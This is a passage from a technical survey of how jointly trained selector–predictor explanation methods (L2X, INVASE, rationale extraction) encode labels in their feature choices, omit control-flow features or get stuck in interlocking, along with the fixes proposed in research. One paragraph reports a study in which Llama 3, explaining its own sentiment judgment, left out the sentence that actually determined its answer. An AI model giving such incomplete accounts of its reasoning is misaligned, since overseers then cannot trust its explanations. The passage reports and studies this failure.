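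BASE-X shows clearer signs of encoding the label in its choice of pixels. It marked some 1s and 7s by keeping only a few pixels or none, much as a code that used the fewest pixels would. Its accuracy fell by 36 percentage points under EVAL-X, compared with 7 for REAL-X, which suggests that joint training is the main cause. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because BASE-X used twice the λ and REAL-X may have kept more pixels. REAL-X probably lost 7 points because its selector favored masks on which its own predictor happened to do well.

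Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) give a second example of a one-pixel code in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*. They tested VIBI, a relative of L2X that also pulls the feature scores toward a common pattern to keep explanations brief. Its retrained predictor was right 72% of the time when given one pixel from an irrelevant part of the image and zeros everywhere else.

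### How a black pixel can carry a signal

Lemma 1 assumes that a special value replaces each hidden feature, so the predictor's input always shows which features the selector kept. L2X uses zeros instead, so a kept black pixel looks the same as a hidden one. If L2X keeps one black pixel, its predictor receives an entirely black image. A code that assigned one fixed pixel to each digit would therefore fail whenever that pixel was black.

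The selector can avoid this by keeping a pixel that contains ink, which becomes the only bright point in the image. An average MNIST digit has ink in roughly 150 pixels. Suppose a code randomly divides the 784 pixels into ten groups, one for each digit, and the selector signals a digit by keeping an inked pixel from its group. The chance that none of the 150 inked pixels falls in that group is about 0.9^150, or one in seven million. For a thin 1 with only 50 inked pixels, the chance is about half a percent, but the code could use the all-black image to signal a 1. Multiplying by zero removes some signals but leaves enough to encode all ten digits.

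INVASE doesn't face this obstacle because its predictor also receives the mask. Changing the value that replaces hidden features doesn't solve the problem. Ellinson and colleagues note that a predictor can also learn to exploit the pattern of hidden features when each one is replaced by its mean.

### Combinatorial shortcuts in film reviews

Qin and colleagues credit Jethani and colleagues with first mentioning the problem, but two papers from June 2020 had already described it. Liang, Bai and colleagues call it a combinatorial shortcut in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (2020). In their example, the selector hides the first half of the features for positive examples and the second half for negative ones, and the predictor relies only on which half is missing. They also observed that the predictor in such a system learns the label's distribution given the selected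 values and the mask.

In the companion paper, Bai and colleagues demonstrated the shortcut with attention, which gives each word a weight instead of keeping or dropping it. They added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDB review. The network that set the weights could read the whole review, but it could put weight only on these four tokens and the first five tokens of the review. The added tokens were the same in every review, so they carried no information about its sentiment.

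When the next layer simply added up the weighted words, "A" received 68% of the weight in positive reviews but 0.1% in negative ones, where the other three added tokens together received 93%. The weights had become a code for the class, which was useful in this setup because the first five words of a review often give little evidence of whether the writer liked the film. But when Bai and colleagues first trained the later layers on random weights and then froze them, the total weight on the four added tokens fell to 7% in positive reviews and 21% in negative ones. The reviews contained as little real evidence as before, so most of the original weight on those tokens must have come from the joint training.

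Liang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in selections of ten words per IMDB review. They gave the selected words to the original sentiment model and to a new predictor trained on those selections, and measured how often each reproduced the original model's label for the whole review. If the selections contain a code, only the new predictor can learn it, because the original model was not trained on them. Their own method gives the selector the original model's output as an extra input. It also trains the selector to make an adversary fail, where the adversary is a second predictor that receives only the unselected words.

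| Selector | Selected words, original model | Selected words, new predictor | Unselected words, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2% | 89.1% | 82.9% |
| Liang and colleagues, without the adversary | 78.3% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Liang and colleagues, full method | 98.5% | 98.7% | 59.1% |

Without the adversary, the new predictor could recover the label almost perfectly from ten words, but the original model often could not. The original model did far better with the words the selector had left out. Masked reviews are out-of-distribution for the original model, which could explain some of the gap, but the full method's selections are masked in the same way and show almost no gap.

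L2X shows no gap either. If its ten-word selections had contained a useful code, the new predictor should have learned it and scored well above 89%. So L2X did not noticeably encode here, although the same objective led to almost pure encoding on MNIST with one pixel, which is not enough to identify a digit. Ten words are usually enough to convey a reviewer's opinion without a code.

Another possible reason is that a selector has to learn to classify before it can encode the answer in its choice of words. Bai and colleagues removed this obstacle by giving L2X's selector the model's output. This adds no information in principle, because the selector could compute the output from the review. Yet when the original model was given only the selected words, its agreement with its prediction on the full review fell from 89.2% to 48.8%, about chance. In one review of a film of *Macbeth*, the selector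 picked words such as "and", as well as rare words like "sporadically" that the model replaces with a single "unknown" token. Agreement rose to 97.1% when they began by training the predictor on random masks.

The results were less consistent on images. Giving the selector the model's output raised agreement from 91.4% to 94.9% on MNIST 3s and 8s, but adding random-mask training lowered it to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that the predictor's task is much harder on images because a few random pixels rarely reveal what is in an image, whereas a few random words usually reveal a review's sentiment.

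### Smaller predictors, stronger penalties and shorter training

Even a very small predictor can learn a one-pixel code. It needs only a table that lists a digit for each pixel, which a single linear layer with 7,840 weights can store. Recognizing a digit from fragments of its strokes takes more capacity, so shrinking the predictor is likely to make selections of real stroke fragments useless before it makes codes useless. The attention experiment is consistent with this. When Bai and colleagues replaced the simple sum with a larger network that takes word order into account, the weight on the meaningless tokens fell from 68% to 17% in positive reviews and from 93% to 85% in negative ones. The larger network still relied on the code, especially for negative reviews.

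Shrinking the selector makes more sense, because a selector that cannot classify the input cannot signal the class through its choice of features. But the smaller selector must still identify which features matter in each input, and on many tasks that may be nearly as hard as classifying.

A stronger penalty tends to make the problem worse because a code uses so few features. The review that called a film "unrealistic, boring and way too long" can serve as an example, with the same invented probabilities as before. Suppose a code keeps "this" from every negative review and nothing from positive ones, and that the labels come from the model, so the selector can determine them with certainty. The code then has a log-likelihood of zero and is penalized for only one word.

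| λ | Best honest selection | Honest score | Code's score | Code's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | unrealistic, boring, way, too, long | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | unrealistic, boring | −0.21 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | boring | −0.42 | −0.20 | 0.22 |

Once λ exceeds 0.47, even "boring" is not worth its penalty, so the best honest selection for this review is empty. If half the reviews are negative, the code incurs an average penalty of λ/2 per review and gains 0.69 over selecting nothing, so it remains worthwhile until λ reaches 1.39. Between these two values, the penalty removes every honest word from the explanation but leaves the code in place. Lowering λ reduces the code's advantage but never reverses it, and at λ = 0 there is no benefit to leaving words out.

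Early stopping has a better chance of helping. A new INVASE selector keeps each feature about half the time, so its predictor at first trains on nearly random masks, and its predictions should roughly reflect the information in the selected features. A code can develop only later, as the two networks adapt to each other. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because accuracy on held-out data can keep improving as the code develops. One could instead test the selections at intervals with a predictor trained on random masks and keep the version of the selector that does best. Jethani and colleagues considered using EVAL-X to choose among trained models in this way, but warn that it would work only to the extent that training had failed to optimize the joint objective.

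## Why features that only decide which others matter get left out

Joint training can also produce a failure that is harder to notice than selecting a single corner pixel, where every selected feature is relevant but an important one is missing. Jethani and colleagues show that control-flow features are omitted in this way. These features affect the label only by determining which other features it depends on.

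The paper's example is predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is informative about the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A joint selector can keep only the heart image when troponin is abnormal and only the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives. A doctor who reads the explanations sees the right image each time but no mention of troponin, and might conclude that the test was unnecessary.

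### The selection reveals the branch

Lemma 2 of Jethani and colleagues assumes that a decision tree generates the label. Each branching point tests a feature, and each leaf i has its own label distribution, which depends on a set of features S_i. No two leaves have the same set. T_i is S_i plus the features tested on the way to leaf i, and the control-flow features for that leaf are those in T_i but not in S_i. According to the lemma, if the penalty rises with every feature kept, selections that omit the control-flow features score better under the joint objective.

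The proof compares two selectors. One keeps all of T_i, so the predictor sees everything the label depends on and can output p(y | x). The other keeps only S_i, which is different for each leaf, so the mask identifies the leaf. The predictor can learn which distribution belongs to which mask, so it can also output p(y | x).

Both selectors therefore reach the same log-likelihood, and their scores differ only in the penalty. If each feature costs λ, the second selector's advantage is

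λ · E[ |T(x)| − |S(x)| ]

where T(x) and S(x) are the sets for the leaf that x reaches. For any λ above zero, this is positive whenever some inputs reach a leaf with a control-flow feature.

The branches' feature sets must differ, but they can overlap. In a tree that Jethani and colleagues draw, the label depends on features 1 to 8 if x11 is at least zero and on features 4 to 10 otherwise. The presence of feature 1 in the predictor's input reveals that x11 is not negative, even though the two branches share five features.

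L2X has no per-feature penalty, but its limit of k selected features can also exclude the control-flow feature. If a user chooses the smallest k that preserves accuracy, there is no room for the control-flow feature. A larger k leaves room for it, but the objective does not favor it over a noise feature.

### An example with three bits

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses a much smaller example, in which a, b and c are fair coin flips. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. c is the control-flow feature because it decides whether y depends on a or b. The one that y depends on is called the bit in use.

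Feature a alone predicts the label with 70% accuracy. The label follows a half the time, matching it with probability 0.9, and follows b the other half, matching a only by chance. If a = 1 and c = 1, the probability of y = 1 is 0.9 given either the full input or {a, c}, but 0.7 given a alone, so {a, c} is sufficient and {a} is not.

Now suppose a joint selector keeps a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The predictor learns that whatever bit it sees is the bit in use, and it trusts that bit with probability 0.9. It is right 90% of the time, and its average log-likelihood is

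0.9 · log 0.9 + 0.1 · log 0.1 = −0.325

Keeping c as well doesn't change this figure. The joint score is −0.325 − λ without c and −0.325 − 2λ with it, so leaving c out scores higher for any positive λ. The table compares these two selectors with three others, and its last column shows how a perfect random-mask predictor would score the same selections.

| Features kept | Average number kept | Log-likelihood, joint predictor | Joint score at λ = 0.05 | Log-likelihood, random-mask predictor |
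|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| bit in use and c | 2 | −0.325 | −0.425 | −0.325 |
| bit in use, plus c when c = 1 | 1.5 | −0.325 | −0.400 | −0.383 |
| bit in use | 1 | −0.325 | −0.375 | −0.441 |
| c when the bit in use is 1, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | −0.325 | −0.350 | −0.693 |

The random-mask predictor cannot tell from the mask which bit is in use, so adding c to the bit in use raises its log-likelihood by 0.116. A selector trained against it should therefore pay for the second feature as long as λ is below 0.116. (When a and b agree, keeping both of them works as well as keeping one of them and c.)

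The last row shows a limit of Lemma 2. Its proof compares only two selectors, and a pure code beats both. This code keeps c half the time, but only as a signal, and either of the other bits would work equally well. The lemma is therefore more useful for describing a selector that has already found the right features in each branch and can still improve its score by dropping the control-flow feature.

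Accuracy would not reveal the omission here. Given only the bit in use, the random-mask predictor still predicts that the label equals that bit, and it is right 90% of the time. It assigns that prediction a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, which affects the log-likelihood but not the accuracy.

Puli and colleagues count this omission as encoding even though the selected bit is relevant. If a = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 when the selector chooses a, but 0.5 when it chooses b. The choice therefore gives information about the label beyond the value of a.

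They also show how confusing the result can be for a reader. Without the noise, the label always equals the bit in use. For an input with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the explanation shows b = 1 and the label is 1. If only c changes, to 1, the explanation shows a = 0 and the label is 0. Neither explanation contains c, so the reader can see that the selected feature has changed but not why.

### Features that matter only through a range of values

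Lemma 2 requires every leaf to use a different set of features. Suppose instead that the label tends to equal a when c = 1 and the opposite of a when c = 0. Both leaves use only a, so keeping a alone would not reveal the branch. The selector can still leave out c when c = 0, as long as it keeps c when c = 1. The predictor then learns to treat a missing c as c = 0.

Ellinson and colleagues generalize this trick in their Theorem A.1 to what they call switch features, which affect the label only through the region their value falls in. Formally, feature i's range contains a region A such that, once the other features are known, the label's distribution is the same for every value of x_i in A. The feature as a whole must still affect the label, either by determining which other features matter, as a control-flow feature does, or directly.

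The theorem states that the selector that minimizes the joint loss differs from the one that minimizes the intended loss, in which the predictor uses only the selected values. The proof builds a cheaper selector from the intended one:

1. Assume λ is small enough that the intended selector keeps every relevant feature. It then keeps x_i for every input.
2. Change the selector so that it drops x_i whenever the value lies in A.
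3. Let the predictor interpret a gap at position i as "x_i is in A". There is no ambiguity, because the selector keeps x_i everywhere else.
4. The predictions stay the same, since the exact value within A does not matter, and the penalty falls by λ for every input in A.

Corollary A.2 applies this to a feature whose entire range divides into such regions, A_1 to A_N. The selector can hide whichever region occurs most often, so the achievable rate of omission is at least

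max over k of P(x_i in A_k)

This rate is 50% for a feature that matters only through its sign and is positive half the time, but it can be much higher. In one of Ellinson and colleagues' examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. If 70% of days are cooler than that, a selector could hide the temperature on all of those days. The explanations for those days would then contain nothing relevant, even though temperature alone determines whether there are sales.

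Theorem A.1 also applies when only part of a feature's range has this property, so it fits the troponin example better than Lemma 2 does. A very high troponin level may well predict death directly, and so do more than determine which of two images matters. But if differences among normal levels don't affect the patient's risk, a joint selector can still leave troponin out of the explanation for everyone with a normal result.

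As Ellinson and colleagues point out, the corollary shows only that there exist a selector and predictor that hide the feature at the stated rate and have a lower joint loss than the intended pair. Training may not find them, because gradient descent can settle on a worse solution that keeps the feature. The stated rate is also not a maximum. In the three-bit example it is 50%, from hiding c on one side only, but hiding c for every input gives a better score. A trained selector could therefore omit a switch feature for none, some or all inputs without contradicting the corollary.

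### How often trained selectors keep the feature

Jethani and colleagues measured the omission on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, which they call S1, S2 and S3. In all three, X11 is the control-flow feature. It is relevant to every example, so a perfect selector would always keep it, whereas a joint selector that fully exploited the loophole in Lemma 2 would never do so.

| Share of examples where the selector keeps X11 | S1 | S2 | S3 |
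|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| L2X | 24% | 31% | 62% |
| INVASE | 41% | 47% | 38% |
| BASE-X | 35% | 25% | 27% |

Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections of X11 to incomplete optimization. For L2X, they suggest that k was large enough to leave room for X11, with no preference for or against it. This explanation does not quite fit the results on S3, where each branch uses four features and k was 5. If L2X had found those four and filled the last place at random from the remaining seven, it would have picked X11 only 14% of the time instead of 62%. Perhaps X11 still helped during training because L2X's repeated draws often produce fewer than k distinct features. The selected features then might not always identify the branch, so the predictor would benefit from seeing X11.

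INVASE's predictor appears to have recovered the missing information from the mask. On S1, its AUROC was 0.803, compared with 0.782 for REAL-X's predictor. When EVAL-X, the separate random-mask predictor, received the same selections, INVASE fell to 0.740 and REAL-X only to 0.774. The ranking of the two methods also reversed on S2 and S3, by smaller margins. These losses are far smaller than those on MNIST because most of the features that INVASE selected were relevant.

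REAL-X had a lower λ than INVASE in these runs (0.05 or 0.1 compared with 0.15 or 0.2), which could explain part of its higher selection rate. Reruns by Ellinson and colleagues make this less likely to be the main reason. They gave REAL-X the higher λ, 0.15 compared with 0.1, and trained each method 20 times on each dataset. REAL-X still kept X11 every time, while INVASE kept it about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%. Their own method, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden features with random draws and had a median of 100%.

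Ellinson and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% from their corollary, since X11 is equally likely to be positive or negative. INVASE's true positive rates fit this explanation. Its median rates in the reruns are exactly those it would have if it found every other relevant feature but hid X11 on exactly one side of zero. On Syn4, hiding X11 on the positive side means finding four of five relevant features there and all three on the other side, an average of 90%. On Syn5, hiding it on the negative side means finding two of three there and all five on the other side, an average of 83%. On Syn6, either side gives 90%. Hiding X11 at random half the time would instead have given about 87% on Syn4 and Syn5.

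Ellinson and colleagues also added X11 to the selections wherever INVASE had missed it. This raised the true positive rates to 99.9%, 99.8% and 99.9%, so INVASE had missed almost no other relevant features.

Hiding X11 for every input would lower the penalty further, but INVASE stops at half, probably because hiding it for the first half makes it harder to hide for the rest. Once the predictor treats a missing X11 as "positive", hiding it for negative inputs as well leads to wrong predictions. The loss would rise until the predictor learned to identify the branch from the other selected features, and training can easily get stuck before that point.

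L2X's 58% is much weaker evidence. Choosing five of the eleven features at random would include X11 about 45% of the time and give a true positive rate of about 45%. L2X's true positive rate on Syn4 was only 44% in these runs. A selector that has learned so little about the other features probably hasn't learned to omit X11 systematically either.

More data did not stop INVASE from leaving out features that only decide which others matter. Its true positive rates were almost the same with a million training examples as with 10,000, as one would expect if the objective itself favors leaving them out.

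The rate can also be far from 50%. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same correlation between every pair of features, varying it from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Averaged over the three datasets, INVASE kept X11 in between 6% of examples (at a correlation of 0.1) and 84% (at 0.9). The 6% is close to the complete omission in Lemma 2, so training can evidently lead INVASE to omit X11 in far more than half of examples. Because each dataset had only one run at each correlation, it is hard to say how much of the variation comes from the correlation and how much from chance.

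### Omission without joint training

LIME, which has no jointly trained predictor, kept X11 in only 18% of examples when the features were uncorrelated, well below the 45% expected from choosing five features at random. LIME fits a linear model, which has no term for one feature changing the role of others. A low selection rate for a control-flow feature is therefore not enough to show that a selector and predictor have learned a code.

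Even REAL-X leaves out control-flow features if it is allowed to select too few features. Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on data like the three-bit example, with two noise features added. It selected the feature in use for at least 80% of inputs. They also tested it on images divided into four patches, where a color patch decides which of two animal pictures determines the label "dog" or "cat". With a limit of one patch, REAL-X selected the animal picture that determined the label for every image, so it always left out the color patch.

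The three-bit table shows the reason for this choice. With a random-mask predictor, the bit in use alone has a log-likelihood of −0.441, while c alone has −0.693, no better than selecting no features. If the explanation can contain only one feature, the bit in use is a better choice than c. With no fixed limit on the number of features, c is still left out once λ exceeds 0.116. Training the predictor on random masks makes a control-flow feature worth selecting, but only if the explanation has room for both it and the features it controls.

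Language models can make the same omission when they explain their own answers. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. A second sentence either ended the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

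## The same two-network design in text classification

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced rationale extraction two years before L2X. The method trains two networks together, a selector that picks words from a text, called the rationale, and a predictor that classifies or rates the text from those words alone. L2X explains a separate model, but in rationale extraction the predictor is itself the model in use.

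Unselected words can still affect the prediction, because the selector reads every word and its choice can depend on all of them. Later papers often wrongly present the two-network design as a guarantee that these words had no effect. One advantage of testing on text is that people can mark the words that justify a label, and researchers can compare the selections with those marks.

### Short selections in unbroken phrases

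Lei and colleagues trained on reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer's look, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth) separately. For a review x with rating y and a mask s, the cost is

cost(s) = (q(m(x, s)) − y)² + λ1·Σ s_t + λ2·Σ |s_t − s_{t−1}|

where q outputs a predicted rating. The second term charges for each word kept, and the third charges for each switch between hidden and kept words, which favors phrases over scattered words. In the clause about the unrealistic, boring film, keeping "unrealistic" and "boring" involves two switches, while keeping "boring" and "too" involves four. Lei and colleagues set λ2 to twice λ1, so the adjacent pair costs 6λ1 and the separated pair 10λ1.

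This design is very close to INVASE, except that it penalizes switches between selected and unselected words and has no baseline network. Both sample each selection independently and use REINFORCE, though a second version of this design makes each choice depend on the earlier ones. L2X kept the joint training but replaced the length penalty with a fixed number of selected features, k, and REINFORCE with a continuous relaxation of the sampling.

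In 994 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect of the beer each sentence describes. The second version of the selector kept 14% of the words for look and 7% for smell and palate. Of the kept words, 96%, 95% and 80% were in sentences about the right aspect for look, smell and palate respectively, compared with 81%, 88% and 65% for a model that ranked words by attention. These results come from training on reviews chosen so that the ratings for different aspects were less correlated. In the full dataset, the correlation between two aspects averages 63.5%, so praise for a beer's smell also helps predict the rating for its look.

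### Codes made of colors and punctuation

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described encoding in text before any of the papers discussed above, and called it "degeneration". In its simplest example, the selector keeps only the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, so the predictor can classify perfectly. Penalties for long or scattered selections don't prevent this, because each selection is a single word.

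They also looked for degeneration in a trained model, using only the passages about a beer's appearance. The method of Lei and colleagues often selected colors. From a positive passage that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass), it selected "dark-brown/black color". Yu, Chang and colleagues suspect that the selector had divided the color words into a positive and a negative group. The method's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. They take this gap as a sign that the code did not carry over to new reviews. The evidence is only suggestive, because color can be a real reason to like or dislike how a beer looks.

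A second experiment is more convincing. The selector also received the label that a full-text classifier predicted, which makes encoding easier. Bai and colleagues later gave L2X the same aid. The table shows the results in percent. The selector kept 10% of the words in the whole reviews and about eight words in the appearance passages. For the whole reviews, precision is the share of kept words that annotators had marked as about appearance.

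| Selector | Whole reviews, accuracy | Whole reviews, precision | Appearance passages, accuracy | Appearance passages, accuracy from the words left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| the same, with complement control | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Given the predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| the same, with complement control | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

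Adding the label as an input raised accuracy almost to the full-text level but lowered precision by 18 points. In the appearance passages, the words the selector left out predicted the label better than those left out by a random selection. The selector was apparently omitting the evidence, even though its own predictor was 87% accurate.

### Training against the words left out

Complement control, their remedy, adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. Liang and colleagues later used the same kind of adversary. Write L_p for the predictor's loss and L_c for the third network's loss. The selector minimizes

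L_p + λ_g · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

plus the penalties for length and scattered words. The added term is zero once the unselected words are worse than the selected ones by a margin h. A selector that keeps a meaningless word and leaves "pretty gross" behind therefore has a higher loss.

Complement control largely repaired the selector that received the label, as the table shows. It did little for the original method on the appearance passages, where accuracy from the remaining words fell only from 74.6% to 73.2%. When two people guessed the sentiment with the selected words blanked out, they were right 63.5% of the time with the original method's selections and 58.0% with those of the label-informed selector under complement control. In a later comparison on beer reviews, complement control changed agreement with human marks by less than one point for smell and palate, and lowered it by almost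 five points for look.

Yu, Chang and colleagues prove that a selection is a best solution to their objective if it is sufficient, compact and leaves too little evidence in the remaining words. The proof does not show the converse, that every best solution is a good explanation. Their test of sufficiency also lets the predictor learn from the selector's choice of which words to keep.

The three-bit example from the previous section, where c decides whether the label follows a or b, provides a counterexample. Complement control does catch the code that keeps c when the bit in use is 1 and nothing otherwise, because the third network can use the presence or absence of c to predict the label as well as the predictor does. But if the selector keeps only the bit in use, the third network receives c and the irrelevant bit, which together carry no information about the label. Its loss is then 0.693,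 the value for guessing, while the predictor's is 0.325. The selection satisfies any margin up to 0.368 even though it omits the control-flow feature, and keeping c as well would only add to the length penalty.

### When the predictor has only seen poor selections

A joint model can also fail when the selector does not encode the label in its choices. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such failure, called interlocking. The selector starts out choosing uninformative sentences, and the predictor learns to predict from those as well as it can but learns nothing about better ones. If the selector then tries a better sentence, the predictor handles it badly, so the selector goes back to its old choice.

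Their example has two sentences, A and B, of which A is more informative. The entries are losses.

| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector keeps A with probability p. The average loss is 20 − 19p with the first predictor and 2 + 8p with the second. With the better predictor at each p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. A selector that starts with p below 2/3 can reduce its loss in small steps only by choosing B more often.

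The general result has the same cause. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. If each selector is paired with its best predictor, the loss becomes the minimum of many linear functions, which is always concave. A concave function can have local minima at several corners, and training may end at any of them.

A concave loss need not create a trap, though, because a straight line is also concave. A predictor that had learned both sentences well might have a loss of 1 on A and 2 on B, averaging 2 − p, and the selector would then move steadily towards A. Interlocking therefore requires a predictor that has not learned the better selection well enough, either because it rarely received that selection in training or because it is too small to learn both. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) found that small networks lose more accuracy from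 joint selection. On IMDB reviews, restricting the language model BERT to about 10% of the words lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the base version and 1.4 for the much smaller "mini" version.

Codes and interlocking need different fixes because a code can be the best solution to the joint objective, whereas interlocking keeps training from reaching the best solution. Better optimization should therefore help with interlocking, but it may make codes more common.

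Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed A2R as a remedy for interlocking. They induced interlocking by first training the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about the beer's look. They then trained both networks to predict the rating for smell or palate. F1 here combines the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the method selected.

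| Aspect and epochs of pretraining | Plain method, F1 | Plain method, chose first sentence | A2R, F1 | A2R, chose first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Smell, 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

In the last row, the plain method always chose the first sentence, which contains the marked words in only 0.2% of test reviews. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure. It was still 75.6%, probably because people who like how a beer looks tend to like its palate too.

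A2R adds a second predictor that reads the whole text, with each part weighted by the selector's probabilities. Because parts with low weights still reach this predictor, it can learn how useful they are. The selector is trained to improve the second predictor's output and to keep the two predictors' outputs close together. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made no difference for look, where the plain method had shown no severe interlocking.

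*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking, as the last row of the table shows. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) remove the cause of interlocking more directly. They freeze each candidate selector, train a new predictor for it from scratch, and score the pair. A genetic algorithm then combines and mutates the best selectors. No selector is paired with a predictor fitted to another selector's choices, but every candidate needs its own full predictor training run. The new predictor also learns from the candidate's selections, so it can still learn a code.

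### Correlations that the selector creates

Many papers on rationale extraction try to remove false correlations already in the data, such as the one between smell and look. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create new false correlations in a clean dataset. In an example they say they chose for effect, the selector kept only a period from a positive beer review. Periods are no more common in positive reviews than in negative ones, but if the selector keeps them mainly from positive reviews, they become a sign of a positive label, as "film" did in the earlier example.

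To show how little a predictor needs, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the first predictor was using meaningless patterns. But it did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized the training fragments. The second predictor may have scored low because it was not trained on text with gaps. The experiment shows how readily a predictor picks up accidental patterns, but this selector had no incentive to turn them into a code.

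Their remedy adds an attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick periods from negative reviews. The predictor then trains to output 50% for each class on whatever the attacker picks.

Suppose the selector keeps a period from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, and the attacker does the reverse. The predictor receives periods with targets of 1 and 0.5 equally often, so it learns to predict a 75% probability of "positive" for a period. The code's loss rises from 0 to 0.29, which is still lower than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A word such as "delicious" is rare in negative reviews, so the attacker can seldom use it, and the predicted probability of "positive" for that word stays near 1. The selector should therefore favor clear evidence over a code,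 but the code still gives a lower loss when the real evidence in a text would give the correct label a probability below 75%.

The measured effect was stronger than this. The attacker usually succeeded against the plain method but only about half the time against the repaired one, whereas it would succeed almost every time against a predictor that still gave periods 75%. A successful attack does not prove that a code exists, though, because many positive reviews contain a real complaint that the attacker could select.

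The next table gives F1 scores with about 10% of the words selected. In *FR* (2022), the selector and predictor share the network that encodes the text, so each benefits from what the other learns.

| Method | Beer look | Beer smell | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.8 | 63.7 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Plain with attacker | 57.8 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 36.4 |
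| FR | 50.8 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| FR with attacker | 57.7 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 47.7 | 39.4 |

The attacker helped in all twelve comparisons, although each score comes from a single random seed and some of the gains for FR are tiny.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025; journal version February 2026), in *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, treat codes, interlocking and false correlations as one problem, in which the selector stops exploring because its current choices already give correct predictions. Their method, PORAT, intervenes during training to push both networks out of that state. After 20 epochs of pretraining on the first sentence, PORAT reached an F1 of 67.1 for palate, compared with 61.0 for the best earlier method they tested. On ordinary beer reviews with about 10% of the words selected, it scored up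 to 8.1 points higher than the best competing method, but on the three hotel datasets it gained less than one point.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues list F1 scores of 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0 for the plain method on beer reviews at 10%, less than 60% of those in Liu and colleagues' table. This gap is larger than most of the improvements either paper reports, and differences in the training reviews may explain part of it.

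### What human-marked words can check

Comparing a selector's choices with the text humans marked can reveal failures that accuracy doesn't, such as keeping punctuation or always picking the wrong sentence. The comparison is less useful for detecting a selector that signals the label through its choice of plausible words. In the beer reviews, the marks cover whole sentences about an aspect, and the suspected color code used words from those sentences. A selector that kept "dark" from positive reviews and "yellow" from negative ones could have perfect precision even if the colors were uninformative.

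The annotated beer reviews are also imbalanced. For the look aspect, Zhao and colleagues count 923 positive reviews and 13 negative ones. A selector could choose good phrases in every positive review and only a comma in every negative one, and its score would barely change. The predictor would still be able to identify the negative reviews by the comma. The hotel sets are balanced, but each has only 200 annotated reviews.

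Agreement also cannot show that the predictor relied on the meaning of the words. If a selector keeps "thick lacing" from positive reviews, a person sees good evidence, but the predictor may be responding to the phrase's position or the number of words kept. A correct explanation can also disagree with human judgment. Dai and Goebel give the example of a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. A doctor would never mark the hospital's name as evidence, but it correctly explains the model's prediction and gives users a reason not to trust the model.

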